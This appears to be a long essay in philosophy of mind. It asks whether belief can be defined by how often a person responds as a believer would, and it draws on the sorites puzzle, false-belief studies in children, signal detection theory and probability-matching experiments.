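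In *When Words Speak Louder Than Actions* (2014), David Rose, Wesley Buckwalter and John Turri studied delusions in which speech and action conflict, such as a patient's insistence that an impostor has replaced his wife. Some philosophers deny that these delusions are beliefs, because the patients often don't act on them, for example by calling the police. In five studies, Rose and his colleagues found that ordinary people readily describe such patients as believing what they say. Repeated assertion was a powerful cue, outweighing contrary behaviour.

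If that holds more widely, people would tend to say that Juliet believes in equality and that the walker believes the ice will hold. Assertion would then be more central to the stereotype than Marcus or Hunter would like. Schwitzgebel's account is compatible with this because it leaves open which dispositions are central. But assertion may not have the same weight in every context. Juliet's students, for example, know what she says about equality but have good reason to care more about their grades.

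Surveys like these can't show that someone is in between. If 37 per cent of respondents say Kate believes and the rest say she doesn't, that may mean she half believes, or that two groups use the word "believe" differently. A yes-or-no question also prevents anyone from giving Schwitzgebel's answer.

A survey also couldn't reveal whether Kate has a stored representation of the date, because that is a question about her memory. We can learn from ordinary usage which responses people treat as signs of belief, but psychologists don't have to classify minds the same way, just as zoologists didn't have to classify whales as fish because people called them fish. Schwitzgebel describes his account as an *explication*, Carnap's term for replacing a somewhat confused everyday concept with a similar but more precise one. By that standard, an account that disagreed with most respondents about Kate could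 still be worth adopting if it described more clearly what she can and can't do with the date.

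## How often must someone respond as a believer would?

Even if philosophers and psychologists agreed on which responses go with the belief that the ice will hold, they would still seem to need a *frequency cutoff*, a response probability above which someone counts as believing, because believers don't respond in those ways every time. The trial figure here is 75 per cent.

Any such cutoff looks arbitrary, partly because "believes" is vague. To apply one, we would also need the probability that the walker responds as a believer would, which depends on how we weight the situations she might be in and what we count as one response. Even if we settled both, measuring that probability would take more observations than anyone is likely to make.

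### One percentage point

The problem of vagueness is a version of the *sorites*, an ancient puzzle named after the Greek word for a heap. Removing one grain from a heap of sand never seems to leave something that isn't a heap, yet someone who keeps going ends up with no sand. For belief, the argument runs:

1. A person who responds as a believer would on 100 per cent of occasions believes that the ice will hold.
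2. If a person who responds that way on n per cent of occasions believes it, so does a person who does so on n − 1 per cent.
3. So a person who never responds that way believes it.

The argument applies its second premise a hundred times, and each application seems plausible. If the walker's response probability fell from 80 to 79 per cent, neither she nor her neighbours would notice, and it would be odd to say that she had lost a belief. The argument also works in reverse. Someone whose response probability is zero doesn't believe, and one more percentage point can't create a belief, so even someone whose probability is 100 per cent doesn't believe.

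People who go through a series of small steps do change their answer somewhere. Stöttinger, Priewasser and Rafetseder (2026), in *Children require more evidence to revise beliefs under gradual perceptual change*, follow up an experiment in which a picture of one object, such as a rabbit, gradually turned into another, such as a duck. Children aged four to eight reported the second object later than adults did. Both groups saw the same pictures, so the difference reflects the viewers and doesn't establish which picture was the first duck. Similarly, if a survey found that most people stop saying "she believes it" at 72 per cent, that wouldn't show that belief ends there.

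### Suitable for what?

"Fragile" raises the same difficulty if, as Manley and Wasserman propose in *On Linking Dispositions and Conditionals* (2008), a fragile thing is one that would break in a "suitable proportion" of cases. They point out that a sturdy concrete block, which isn't fragile, might break if someone dropped it on one particular corner at exactly the right angle, so breaking in one case isn't enough. Breaking in every case isn't required either, because a fragile crystal glass might survive one particular kind of drop.

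Vetter, in *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?*, accepts this insight but asks what the proportion has to be suitable *for*. She estimates that a typical fragile thing breaks in at least 70 per cent of the cases in which someone drops it. Manley and Wasserman's own character Fred is disposed to become violent in the evening, though he would do so on only about a third of evenings. If we count every situation a glass could be in, including years in a cupboard, it may break in fewer than 1 per cent of them and still be fragile. So a "suitable" proportion can lie almost anywhere between none and all, and defining it as whichever proportion makes the thing fragile would tell us nothing.

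A believer's proportion would vary in the same way. The walker might say yes nearly every time someone asks her about the ice, but she says it in only a tiny fraction of the situations in her life. For fragility, Vetter suggests counting all situations and setting a uniformly low cutoff. That works badly for belief, since people who are quite unsure about the ice also sometimes say yes.

Vetter also raises the problem of a plate that has a 1 per cent chance of surviving any drop. It is not strictly true in any case that the plate *would* break, so the proportion of cases in which it would break is zero, even though the plate is clearly fragile. Manley and Wasserman can say "would probably break" instead, but they then need two cutoffs, one for the probability of breaking in a given case and one for the proportion of cases in which that probability is high enough. Vetter prefers to include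 the outcome in the description of each case, which leaves only one proportion to set.

For people, the choice between one cutoff and two can affect who counts as a believer. Suppose one walker has a 90 per cent chance of responding in 80 per cent of situations and never responds in the rest. Another has a 72 per cent chance of responding in every situation. Both respond 72 per cent of the time overall, so with a single cutoff of 75 per cent, neither believes that the ice will hold. With two cutoffs of 75 per cent, one for the chance of responding in a situation and one for the share of situations where that chance is high enough, only the first walker believes it.

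Perhaps dispositions don't need proportions. Gasparri (2021), in *Proportional dispositional predicates*, discusses Aimar's proposal that a fragile thing can break *easily*, whereas a breakable thing can break somehow or other. A believer would then be someone who can *readily* say that the ice will hold. Gasparri thinks the proposal has counterexamples and combines it with proportions instead. The line between answering readily and answering with a little reluctance is also no sharper than the line between 80 and 79 per cent.

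### At home and at the edge

Suppose that on 95 per cent of the occasions when the subject comes up at home, the walker says that the ice is safe. At the edge of the pond, with no friend holding her sleeve and no other excuse, she steps onto it on 40 per cent of occasions. If we give talk a weight of w and action a weight of 1 − w, her overall response probability is

0.95w + 0.40(1 − w)

With equal weights, this comes to 67.5 per cent. If talk counts nine times as much as action, it is 89.5 per cent, and if action counts nine times as much as talk, it is 45.5 per cent. With our trial cutoff of 75 per cent, she counts as a believer only on the second of these three weightings. She would count as one on any weighting that gives talk more than about 64 per cent of the weight.

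We could weight each kind of situation by how often it occurs. If the walker discusses the ice at home nine times for every visit to the pond, talk gets nine times the weight. But then she might start to count as believing that the ice will hold just because an uncle has moved in and keeps asking her about it. Weighting situations by their importance avoids this, but then the weights depend on who wants to know whether she believes it, as they did for the colleague waiting across the pond.

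Schwitzgebel thinks this flexibility makes "believes" more useful, as it does for words that describe character traits. "Generous" is a useful word even though we have no formula for how much generosity towards friends makes up for meanness towards waiters. He also points out that having a single disposition may not be a yes-or-no matter. If the walker has a 40 per cent chance of crossing when she is at the edge, it could be unclear whether she is disposed to cross, even before anyone weighs this against what she says.

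The average also hides differences between situations. A second walker might waver equally in both, saying yes on 67.5 per cent of occasions at home and stepping out on 67.5 per cent of occasions at the edge. With equal weights, she gets the same score as the first walker, who is confident in conversation but timid on the bank.

### Four hundred and forty mornings

Suppose we ignore weighting and estimate the walker's probability of saying yes to one question under one set of conditions. A neighbour asks her twenty times, and she says yes sixteen times, a response frequency of 80 per cent. The standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the probability runs from about 56 to 94 per cent. If the true probability were 56 per cent, she would say yes sixteen or more times in only about one in forty sets of twenty answers, and if it were 94 per cent, she would say yes sixteen or fewer times about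 equally rarely. Our cutoff of 75 per cent falls well inside the interval.

More questions would narrow it. Suppose we want to tell a probability of 80 per cent from one of 75 per cent. We accept a 5 per cent risk of mistaking 75 for something higher, and we want an 80 per cent chance of noticing if the figure really is 80. The usual approximation for the number of trials is

n ≈ [(1.645 × √(0.75 × 0.25) + 0.842 × √(0.80 × 0.20)) / 0.05]² ≈ 440

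If the neighbour asks once on each of forty icy mornings a year, this takes eleven years. Distinguishing 80 per cent from 79 per cent by the same standard takes more than ten thousand mornings, or about 250 years.

The belief might well change in the meantime. The neighbour could ask all 440 questions in one afternoon instead, but then the answers would influence one another. After saying yes thirty times, the walker may go on saying it to be consistent, or may wonder why he keeps asking and begin to doubt the ice. Her mood that afternoon also affects every answer. If any two of her answers have a correlation of just 0.05, the 440 together are about as informative about her usual probability as 19 independent ones:

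440 / (1 + 439 × 0.05) ≈ 19

The walker may still have a definite response probability that is hard to measure, just as the stars had definite distances during the centuries when astronomers struggled to measure them. But that difficulty does mean that nobody who says "she believes it" in ordinary life is reporting a measurement precise enough for a sharp cutoff to matter.

### What counts as one response?

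To calculate a frequency, we have to divide behaviour into units. Suppose that in one week a neighbour asks the walker five times whether the ice will hold, and she says yes four times. She also reaches the bank on four mornings. On three she takes the path, and on the fourth she crosses the pond in forty steps. If a crossing counts as one response, she responded as a believer would five times out of nine, or 56 per cent. But each step is also a chance to turn back, and if we count each step as a response, she did so 44 times out of 48, or 92 per cent.

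Counting each step across the pond as a separate response seems silly, but it isn't obvious why. Someone who stops halfway and runs back has surely done something relevant between the first step and the last. Speech raises the same problem, because "Yes, yes, go on, it'll hold" could be one response or several. We also have to decide what counts as an opportunity to respond. If the walker passes the pond on her way home without looking at it, we could count that as a failure to cross or as no test at all. Treating behavior as extended activities, as Baum does, avoids counting separate responses, but we still have to decide when one activity ends and another begins.

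### Where psychologists draw the line

Developmental psychologists have to make these decisions whenever they test whether young children understand that other people can have false beliefs. In the best-known test, a doll called Sally puts a ball in her basket and leaves. While she is away, another doll, Anne, moves the ball, and the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for it. A child who points to the basket passes. Understanding that beliefs can be false is more general than believing that the ice will hold, but here too researchers have to decide how many right answers are enough.

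Wellman, Cross and Watson (2001), in *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development*, combined 178 studies of this kind. Early studies found that older preschoolers consistently passed and younger children consistently failed, but later ones found some understanding in three-year-olds, or found that changing the task helped them. Wellman and colleagues concluded that children's concept of belief changes in the preschool years, and that confusing tasks alone don't explain the results.

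Studies differ in where they set the pass mark. *The Early Social Cognition Inventory (ESCI)* gives a child the point for one correct answer about Sally. *The medium helps the message*, a study of which statements children accept, requires three points out of five. *Functional recruitment and connectivity of the cerebellum is associated with the emergence of Theory of Mind in early childhood*, a brain-imaging study, requires four correct answers out of six. *False belief understanding and "cool" inhibitory control in 3-and 4-years-old Italian children* reports how many children correctly answered both a question about what they themselves had believed and one about somebody else.

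The table shows how much a child's chance of passing depends on the rule, assuming the child has a fixed probability of answering each question correctly and the answers don't affect one another.

| Rule | Probability 50% | Probability 60% | Probability 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One right answer to one question | 50% | 60% | 80% |
| At least three right out of five | 50% | 68% | 94% |
| At least four right out of six | 34% | 54% | 90% |
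| Two right out of two | 25% | 36% | 64% |

A child who is right 60 per cent of the time will probably pass under the first three rules and probably fail under the last. The effect also appears among real children in the Italian results, where 42 per cent of the three-year-olds passed the question about their own belief and 19 per cent passed the question about someone else's, but only 15 per cent passed both.

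The studies also differ in what they count as one success. In *Association Between Children's Theory of Mind and Responses to Insincere Praise Following Failure*, a child had to answer four questions about a story correctly, including two that tested memory, to earn one point. In *White matter maturation is associated with the emergence of Theory of Mind in early childhood*, three questions about one mouse's mistake were worth a point each. A child who gets one question wrong earns nothing under the first scheme but may get two points out of three under the second.

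These rules are reasonable for comparing groups. If a researcher applies the same rule to everyone, it may not matter much that another rule would have classified some children differently. But we can learn little about any one child from a group result. Baker, Leslie and colleagues (2016), in *Bayesian change-point analysis reveals developmental change in a classic theory of mind task*, point out that if 80 per cent of five-year-olds pass, then 80 per cent of them may always pass, or every child may pass 80 per cent of the time, or half may always pass and the rest pass 60 per cent of the time.

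To study children individually, Baker and colleagues tested 52 of them in Britain and the United States about once a month, changing the materials each time and never telling the children whether they were right. Each child completed 21 trials on average. The researchers then compared whether a constant probability of passing or one that changed at some point better fitted each child's record. They called the evidence substantial if it favoured one description over the other by about three to one.

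Nine of the children passed their first three trials, so the researchers set them aside as unlikely to improve. Of the other 43, only 13 gave substantial evidence about whether their probability of passing had changed. It had changed for nine of them but not for the other four, who had failed nearly every trial. As with the walker, there were too few observations. Even after months of testing, most of the records were too short to show whether the probability had changed, let alone what it was.

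Ten of the less conclusive records came from children who passed between 10 and 90 per cent of the time and showed no clear change. Baker and colleagues call such children "stably unstable". Only about 12 per cent of the preschoolers went suddenly from nearly always failing to nearly always passing. One of them passed about 50 per cent of the time overall, almost the same rate as a child who wavered from start to finish. If a 75 per cent cutoff were applied to the whole record, neither child would count as understanding false beliefs, although the first was passing regularly by the end.

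Schwitzgebel (1999) had already argued, in *Gradual Belief Change in Children*, that children must often spend time in between understanding and not understanding, because major changes in understanding are unlikely to happen in an instant. He complained that research on false belief largely overlooked this. The unstable records fit his view well. They also fit the view that Baker and colleagues favour, on which a child may already have the underlying competence but need other abilities that vary from day to day, such as holding back the tempting answer, to express it.

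A child who passes the task half the time may half understand, on Schwitzgebel's view, or may understand fully and be distracted half the time, on Baker and colleagues' view. We can't tell which by counting right answers, and a child who is guessing between two baskets will also get about half of them right. If distraction prevented the right response, we shouldn't count the failure against the child. So we need to know why a response failed to occur before we can decide whether to include the failure in the frequency.

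### A boundary nobody can find

One reply to the sorites is that its second premise is false. According to *epistemicism*, which Timothy Williamson defends in *Vagueness* (1994), vague words have sharp boundaries that we can't know. On this view, removing one particular grain turns a heap into something that isn't a heap, and perhaps belief begins at an exact response probability, say 78.34 per cent. We can't find the boundary because it depends on how everybody uses the word, in ways too complicated to trace. If people had used "believes" slightly differently, the boundary would have moved slightly but our judgements about close cases would have stayed the same, so those judgements aren't knowledge even when they're correct.

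Epistemicism keeps ordinary logic intact, since every person either is or isn't above the cutoff. It also separates ignorance of a person's probability from ignorance of the cutoff. The neighbour with sixteen yeses out of twenty doesn't know the walker's probability, and more mornings would help him estimate it. An epistemicist says that even if he knew it to ten decimal places, he might not know whether it was high enough for belief.

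It is hard to believe that people's habits of speech determine a boundary at 78.34 rather than 78.35 per cent, but the same objection applies to heaps. Belief has the further difficulty that a hidden cutoff is no use without a hidden weighting of talk against action and a hidden rule for counting crossings, so usage would have to fix all three exactly. An epistemicist can consistently accept this, but has to suppose a great many unknowable facts to avoid saying that one word lacks an exact boundary.

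### Many acceptable cutoffs

*Supervaluationism*, which Kit Fine developed in the 1970s, holds that a vague word can be made precise in many acceptable ways. A statement is true if it is true on all of them, false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise neither. Suppose the acceptable cutoffs run from 60 to 85 per cent. Someone who responds as a believer would 95 per cent of the time then believes that the ice will hold, and someone who does so 30 per cent of the time doesn't. If someone does so 70 per cent of the time, the statement that they believe it is neither true nor false.

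The second premise of the sorites is false on this view too, because each acceptable cutoff has a step that crosses it, though the step varies with the cutoff. Oddly, this makes it true that there is a percentage at which belief ends, but not true of any particular percentage that belief ends there.

The range has to cover weights as well as cutoffs. With equal weights, the walker scores 67.5 per cent, and it is indefinite whether she believes the ice will hold. If talk counts nine times as much as action, she scores 89.5 per cent, which is above every acceptable cutoff, and with the opposite weights she falls below them all. If all three weightings are acceptable, then some ways of making "believes" precise count her as a believer and others don't, so it is neither true nor false that she believes the ice will hold. This is close to Schwitzgebel's view of in-between cases.

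Supervaluationism is weakest at the edges of the range of acceptable cutoffs. If 60 per cent is the lowest acceptable cutoff, we can ask why 60 is acceptable and 59 isn't, which starts a second sorites. Supervaluationists usually answer that "acceptable" is vague too. This seems true, but it means the theory describes the vagueness of belief without removing it.

### A cutoff for a purpose

People often draw lines for practical reasons without claiming that the world has a boundary there. The walker's colleague, for example, has to decide whether to begin a meeting early. Suppose he gains 1 if he begins early and she has crossed the pond in time, and loses 3 if she hasn't. If p is her probability of crossing, beginning early is worthwhile when

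p × 1 − (1 − p) × 3 > 0

which means that p has to be more than 0.75. So our trial cutoff, which looked arbitrary, is exactly right for him. A park warden has other concerns. If a fence costs 1 and would prevent an accident costing 20 whenever she would otherwise have stepped onto dangerous ice, the fence is worth building as soon as p is above 0.05.

This explains why different cutoffs can be sensible, and why nobody needs to show that 75 per cent is better than 74 in general. But the cutoff is only as exact as the stakes used to set it, and few people know to within a few per cent how much an early meeting is worth to them.

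But the calculation doesn't involve belief. The colleague and the warden both need to know how likely the walker is to step onto the ice, and once they know that, it makes no difference to them whether she counts as believing anything. It would also be strange for the warden to say she believes the ice will hold and the colleague to say she doesn't, when they agree about everything she is likely to do. And the price of fencing could fall without anybody changing their mind about the ice.

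Schwitzgebel's more modest view is that our purposes affect how much weight each disposition gets but don't set an exact cutoff. This view works better, and it fits how people talk. They say "she doesn't *really* believe it" when they are about to rely on what she will do.

### Only degrees

One could report the probability that someone responds as a believer would, without deciding who counts as a believer. Skinner's concept of response strength already allowed this, since he set no level at which belief begins. Baker and colleagues recommend something similar for false-belief tasks, because they think the probability of passing is more informative than a division into passers and failers. They also suggest that a middling probability, which psychologists usually dismiss as chance, may be a state worth studying in its own right.

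This is good advice for researchers. A report that a child went from 12 to 50 per cent, as one of theirs did, contains information that would be lost if the child were simply recorded as having "failed". It is less satisfactory as an account of belief, because we would need a list of probabilities, such as 95 per cent at home and 40 per cent at the edge, and combining them into one degree raises the problem of weights again.

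A logician might keep the word "believes" and let its *truth* come in degrees. Suppose that "she believes it" is true to degree n/100 of a person who responds n per cent of the time. In the logic of the Polish philosopher Jan Łukasiewicz, a conditional whose first part is true to degree a, and whose second part is true to a lower degree b, is itself true to degree 1 − a + b. Each step of the sorites therefore has a truth value of

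1 − n/100 + (n − 1)/100 = 0.99

Every step is almost completely true, which is why the argument is tempting. But the degree of truth may fall by 0.01 at each step, so after a hundred steps it can reach zero. This is a neat diagnosis, though it replaces the question of where belief begins with the question of why "she believes it" should be true of someone to degree 0.80 and not 0.81.

### Is the vagueness a fault?

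Dispositionalists can say what belief is without stating a cutoff, because "believes" is plainly vague. Similarly, "A bachelor is an unmarried man" is a good definition although "man" has no exact lower age limit, because "bachelor" doesn't have one either. Adding an exact age would make the definition worse, and a sharp cutoff would make an analysis of belief worse for the same reason.

A good analysis of a word should be vague about the same cases that puzzle people who understand the word. Defining "bachelor" as "unmarried man" passes this test, because an unmarried boy of seventeen is an unclear case of both a man and a bachelor. We can test a frequency analysis of belief the same way.

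A walker might waver, saying that the ice will hold and stepping onto it about two times in three. Most people would be unsure whether she believes it will hold, and an analysis with a vague cutoff near that frequency correctly leaves the question open. The analysis does worse with a walker who keeps her short cut across the ice secret and answers truthfully only one time in ten. She clearly believes that the ice will hold, though her response frequency is far below any plausible cutoff. We can exclude the occasions when she is hiding something, but only because we have already worked out what she believes.

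It also does badly with Juliet, the professor who argues for racial equality but reacts to her students as if it were false. Suppose she defends equality every time and shows the bias every time. Neither frequency is then near a borderline. Whether she believes in equality is unclear because her responses conflict, and measuring them more often wouldn't help. A frequency analysis can produce an intermediate figure by averaging her arguments with her reactions, but the resulting 50 per cent would also describe someone who argues for equality half the time and treats students fairly half the time.

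This makes "believes" vague in a different way from "tall". Nobody can say exactly how many centimetres make a man tall, but his height is a definite number we can measure without first deciding whether he is tall. The walker has no such number until we have chosen the weights, divided her behaviour into units and excused some of her failures to respond. A dispositionalist can do without an exact cutoff, as Schwitzgebel does, but it is harder to defend the claim that belief is a single response frequency above a vague cutoff.

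## Does a response frequency measure a degree of belief?

How often someone says yes can easily differ from how confident she is, whether or not some response frequency marks the point where belief begins. The walker might say yes on 70 per cent of the mornings when a neighbour asks whether the ice will hold, without being 70 per cent confident that it will.

Suppose her credence is 0.7 every morning, and the neighbour accepts only a yes or a no. If she wants to be right as often as possible, she should say yes every time, because yes is the more likely answer. Her response frequency is then 100 per cent, as it would be if her credence were 0.51 or 0.99. If she is also *calibrated*, meaning that 70 per cent of the claims she believes to degree 0.7 are true, she is right on 70 per cent of mornings.

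A second walker has the same credence but says yes on a random 70 per cent of mornings and no on the others. Psychologists call this *probability matching*. Her yeses are right 70 per cent of the time and her noes 30 per cent of the time, so overall she is right

0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58

or 58 per cent of the time. Her response frequency equals her credence, but she gives up twelve right answers in every hundred.

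A third walker also says yes on 70 per cent of mornings, but she always gives the answer she thinks more likely. Her credence is 0.9 on seven mornings in ten and 0.2 on the other three. If she is calibrated, she is right 87 per cent of the time. She is fairly sure of her answer every morning, while the second walker never is, but the neighbour's tally of yeses is the same for both. He would need to know how each walker turns her credence into an answer to infer a credence from a response frequency.

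### What a threshold is

Psychologists who study perception have plotted response frequencies since the nineteenth century. In a typical hearing experiment, the experimenter plays a tone many times at each of several volumes, and the listener says each time whether she heard anything. The share of "yes" answers rises from near zero for the faintest tones to near 100 per cent for the loudest, usually along an S-shaped *psychometric curve*.

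The *threshold* is the volume at which the curve reaches a height the experimenter has chosen. If the listener answers yes or no, experimenters usually choose 50 per cent. In another common design, the tone comes in one of two intervals and the listener has to say which. She would be right half the time by guessing, so experimenters often choose 75 per cent, halfway between guessing and a perfect score.

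Psychologists who use 75 per cent to define a hearing threshold could choose 70 or 80 per cent instead, which would put the threshold at a slightly different volume. Nobody thinks that a listener hears the tone at 75 per cent and doesn't hear it at 74. The convention is useful because it lets researchers compare two people, or two tones, at the same level of performance. So although the proposed frequency cutoff for belief is also 75 per cent, the psychologists' practice doesn't support it.

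The psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone used response frequencies to compare sensations. As Moscati explains in *Measuring the Economizing Mind in the 1940s and 1950s*, Thurstone's subjects saw the same pair of lights repeatedly and said which was brighter. Their answers varied because of errors, distraction or changes in sensitivity. Thurstone ranked one light above the other if a subject called it brighter more than half the time.

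For Thurstone, if someone picks one light as the brighter of two 95 per cent of the time, the two look further apart to her, relative to how much her impressions vary, than if she picks it 55 per cent of the time. The frequency reflects how the lights look to her over many trials. She may feel sure of her answer on every trial, including the ones where she picks the dimmer light.

### Evidence and criterion

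A psychometric curve also depends on how willing someone is to say yes. Of two people with equally good hearing, one may say yes at the slightest hint of a tone and the other only when she is certain. *Signal detection theory*, which dates from the 1940s and 1950s and grew partly out of work on radar, separates this willingness from the sensory evidence a person has.

Suppose the walker glances at the pond each morning and gets an impression of how thick the ice is. Let X be the strength of that impression. Even when the ice is thick, X varies with the light and with how tired she is. Suppose that on thick-ice mornings it follows the bell-shaped normal distribution, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. She says yes whenever X is above her *response criterion*, c, which is the amount of evidence she requires. The probability that she says yes on a thick-ice morning is then

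P(yes) = Φ((μ − c)/σ)

Φ(z) is the probability that a normally distributed quantity falls below the point z standard deviations above its mean, so Φ(0) is 0.5 and Φ(1) is about 0.84. She is more likely to say yes if the ice looks thicker to her, which raises μ, or if she becomes less demanding, which lowers c.

If σ is 1, a walker with μ = 1 and c = 0 says yes on 84 per cent of thick-ice mornings, and so does a walker with μ = 2 and c = 1, because μ − c is 1 for both. The second walker gets stronger evidence, but she also requires more of it.

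Their answers differ on mornings when the ice is thin. If X has a mean of 0 for both walkers on those mornings, the first says yes 50 per cent of the time (Φ(0)) and the second 16 per cent (Φ(−1)). The first walker is bad at telling thick ice from thin and says yes freely, while the second is better at it and more careful.

We can check this by having the neighbour fine the walkers for every wrong yes. They should then raise their criteria for saying yes, though the ice looks the same to them as before. The table gives the percentage of yeses on thick-ice mornings, then the percentage on thin-ice mornings.

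| Criterion c | Walker with μ = 1 | Walker with μ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84 and 50 | 98 and 50 |
| 1 | 50 and 16 | 84 and 16 |
| 2 | 16 and 2 | 50 and 2 |

As the fines rise, each walker's results move down her own column. The first walker says yes on 84 per cent of thick-ice mornings at first and on only 16 per cent by the end, but no fine or reward gives her the pairs of figures in the other walker's column. Two or three levels of payment are therefore enough to separate her evidence from her criterion.

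Confidence ratings serve the same purpose in less time. The neighbour can ask each walker to choose between "certainly", "probably", "probably not" and "certainly not". Counting only "certainly" as a yes gives the frequencies for a strict criterion. Counting "probably" as well gives those for a looser one, and counting everything except "certainly not" gives those for the loosest. One winter of answers therefore provides three rows of the table.

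The model also shows how a yes is related to a credence. Suppose thick and thin ice are equally common, and σ is 1 on both kinds of morning. By Bayes' theorem, the credence that an impression of strength X supports is

1 / (1 + e^(μ²/2 − μX))

This comes to 0.38 at the first walker's criterion, X = 0, and 0.5 at the second's, X = 1. If their credences fit their evidence, the first says yes whenever her credence is above 0.38, and the second whenever hers is above 0.5. On this model, the 84 per cent is the share of thick-ice mornings on which a walker's credence is above her own limit, so it needn't be close to her credence on any particular morning.

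### Half the time at poker dice

In a 1949 experiment at Harvard, the statistician Frederick Mosteller and the psychology student Philip Nogee used a choice frequency of 50 per cent for a different purpose, to try to measure what money is worth to people. The experiment is useful here because they told their subjects the odds, so we have some idea what the subjects' credences were.

According to Moscati, the subjects were ten Harvard undergraduates and five Massachusetts National Guardsmen, who received a dollar at the start of each session. On each trial they saw a hand of poker dice and a prize, which ranged from two and a half cents to about five dollars. A subject could refuse the bet or roll five dice. He won the prize if he beat the hand and lost five cents if he didn't.

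Mosteller and Nogee wanted to find the prize that made each subject indifferent between betting and refusing, but it isn't obvious what behavior would show indifference. Moscati wonders whether the subject would have to hesitate for long enough. The standard theory of choice also assumed that preferences are fixed, but subjects accepted a bet on one occasion and refused it on another. So Mosteller and Nogee borrowed Thurstone's idea and counted a subject as indifferent when he accepted a bet half the time.

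From that point they could calculate a value. Let refusing be worth 0 and losing five cents be worth −1. If a subject has a one-in-three chance of beating the hand and is indifferent when the prize is M, then

1/3 × u(M) + 2/3 × (−1) = 0

where u(M) is the *utility* of the prize, or how much it is worth to him. So u(M) is 2. Mosteller and Nogee repeated this with other hands to draw a curve for each subject. The students' curves tended to show a dislike of risk, and the guardsmen's a liking for it. One undergraduate chose so erratically that he had no usable curve. When the experimenters used the curves to predict choices between more complicated bets, the predictions were roughly right, though not as good as they had hoped.

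A subject might almost never bet against a particular hand for a prize of seven cents, but do so half the time for eleven and almost always for sixteen. His acceptance frequency would climb from near zero to near 100 per cent, even though he knows that his chance of beating the hand is one in three throughout. The frequency depends on how attractive the bet is, and therefore on the prize as well as the odds.

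Ward Edwards found evidence that gamblers treat stated odds as if they were different odds, so this subject's credence may really have been 0.4. That would be a serious problem for Mosteller and Nogee, who needed the right probability to calculate a utility. But it wouldn't help anyone who wants to read credences from frequencies, because a credence of 0.4 would presumably also stay the same as the prize went up.

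### Guessing which light comes on

Frequencies might measure degrees of belief better if every right answer earns the same reward. In a standard experiment, subjects repeatedly guess which of two lights will come on next. Green comes on 70 per cent of the time and red 30 per cent, in random order. Many subjects match these frequencies, guessing green about 70 per cent of the time, although they would be right more often if they always guessed green. If everybody matched, we could read their credences directly from how often they made each guess.

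But the matching depends on the circumstances. In *A Re-Examination of Probability Matching and Rational Choice* (2002), Shanks, Tunney and McCarthy report three experiments in which they gave people large payments, regular and meaningful feedback, and long training. In each experiment, a large proportion of the subjects learnt to choose the better option consistently, and all three changes contributed to this. So payment and practice can push someone's frequency of guessing green from 70 towards 100 per cent. She has probably just found a better way to use the same credence, since it would be odd to say that she has become certain that the next light will be green.

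People match probabilities even when they already know the odds. Rubinstein (2002) asked two classes of 50 and 74 undergraduates to guess the colours of five cards in sealed envelopes. Green was the most likely colour for every card, so five greens was the best set of guesses, but only 42 per cent of one class and 38 per cent of the other chose it. About 30 per cent of the students guessed two greens, a blue, a yellow and a brown, roughly in proportion to the probabilities.

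One explanation is *expectation matching*, which *Probability matching in choice under uncertainty* describes as a quick intuition about what will happen. If the green light comes on three quarters of the time, people expect three greens in the next four trials. They then guess green three times in four, answering the easier question of what to expect instead of the question of how best to guess.

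On this explanation, the frequency of someone's guesses reflects her belief about how many of the lights will be green. A credence is different from such a belief, as Elliott (2019) explains in *Betting against the Zen Monk*. His confidence that he will never be a karaoke world champion is about his singing, not about a probability. Similarly, someone can be certain that three of the next four lights will be green and have a credence of 0.75 that the next one will be.

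People may also match because they are looking for a pattern. If the lights followed one, a person who had worked it out would guess green 70 per cent of the time and never be wrong. Gaissmaier and Schooler (2008), in *The smart potential behind probability matching*, found that people who matched when the lights came on at random were more likely to notice a pattern when there was one. A subject who thinks she has found a pattern may be nearly certain of red on one guess and of green on a later one. Like the third walker, she could say "green" 70 per cent of the time without ever having a credence of 0.7.

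### Are answers samples?

According to the *sampling hypothesis*, response frequencies sometimes match credences because a person who is uncertain mentally draws a possible answer at random, with each answer's probability equal to her credence in it. If the walker's credence is 0.7 and she goes by a single draw, she says yes 70 per cent of the time.

In *Rational Variability in Children's Causal Inferences* (2013), Stephanie Denison and colleagues showed four- and five-year-olds a collection of coloured blocks, one of which fell unseen into a machine, and asked them several times to guess its colour. Overall, the children guessed each colour in proportion to its share of the blocks. Guesses depended on each other less among children who waited a week between them than among children who made them all in one session. That suggests the children drew each guess separately, rather than changing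 their answers because an adult had asked them the same thing twice.

The last of the four experiments tested whether the children were only copying the proportions they could see. The researchers picked the block in two steps, so that the chance of each colour differed from its share of all the blocks. The children's guesses followed the chances rather than the shares.

In *One and Done?* (2014), Edward Vul and colleagues argue that a few draws, or even one, can be the best policy if drawing takes time, even though more draws would be more accurate. Suppose someone's credence is 0.7, each question takes ten seconds, and each draw adds another second. With one draw she is right 58 per cent of the time, which gives about 3.2 right answers a minute. If she takes three draws and goes with the majority, she is right 61 per cent of the time but gets only about 2.8 right answers a minute, because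 she is slower. Tossing a coin without making any draws would give her 3.0.

The number of draws also affects what we can infer from a frequency. With a credence of 0.7, the walker says yes 70 per cent of the time if she makes one draw, 78 per cent if she goes by the majority of three, and 92 per cent if she goes by the majority of eleven. A frequency of 78 per cent could therefore mean a credence of 0.78 and one draw, or a credence of 0.7 and three. To infer her credence from the frequency, the neighbour would have to find out how many draws she makes, as well as her response criterion.

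Richard Murray, Khushbu Patel and Alan Yee tested one version of the idea in *Posterior Probability Matching and Human Perceptual Decision Making* (2015). They showed people exactly the same sequence of images twice. Someone who has a credence of 0.7 about a particular image, and answers with a fresh draw each time, should give the same answer on both occasions with probability

0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58

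Someone who always gives the likelier answer should repeat her answers more often than someone who matches, though not every time, because her perception varies a little. Practised observers were more consistent than the matching models predicted, and some were more accurate than any such model could be. Signal detection theory fit the results better. Murray and his colleagues leave open whether beginners match, so their findings don't contradict those about children.

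Rubinstein's card guesses are also hard to explain as samples. If a student had drawn each of the five guesses independently, the chance of getting two greens, a blue, a yellow and a brown would be less than 8 per cent, whatever the mix of colours. About 30 per cent of the students chose that combination. They seem to have put together a set of guesses that looked right, as expectation matching predicts.

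I suspect people sometimes answer by sampling, particularly when they are young, hurried or new to a task. But before using their response frequencies to measure credence, we would have to check that they were sampling and find out how many draws they took.

### Ramsey's bets

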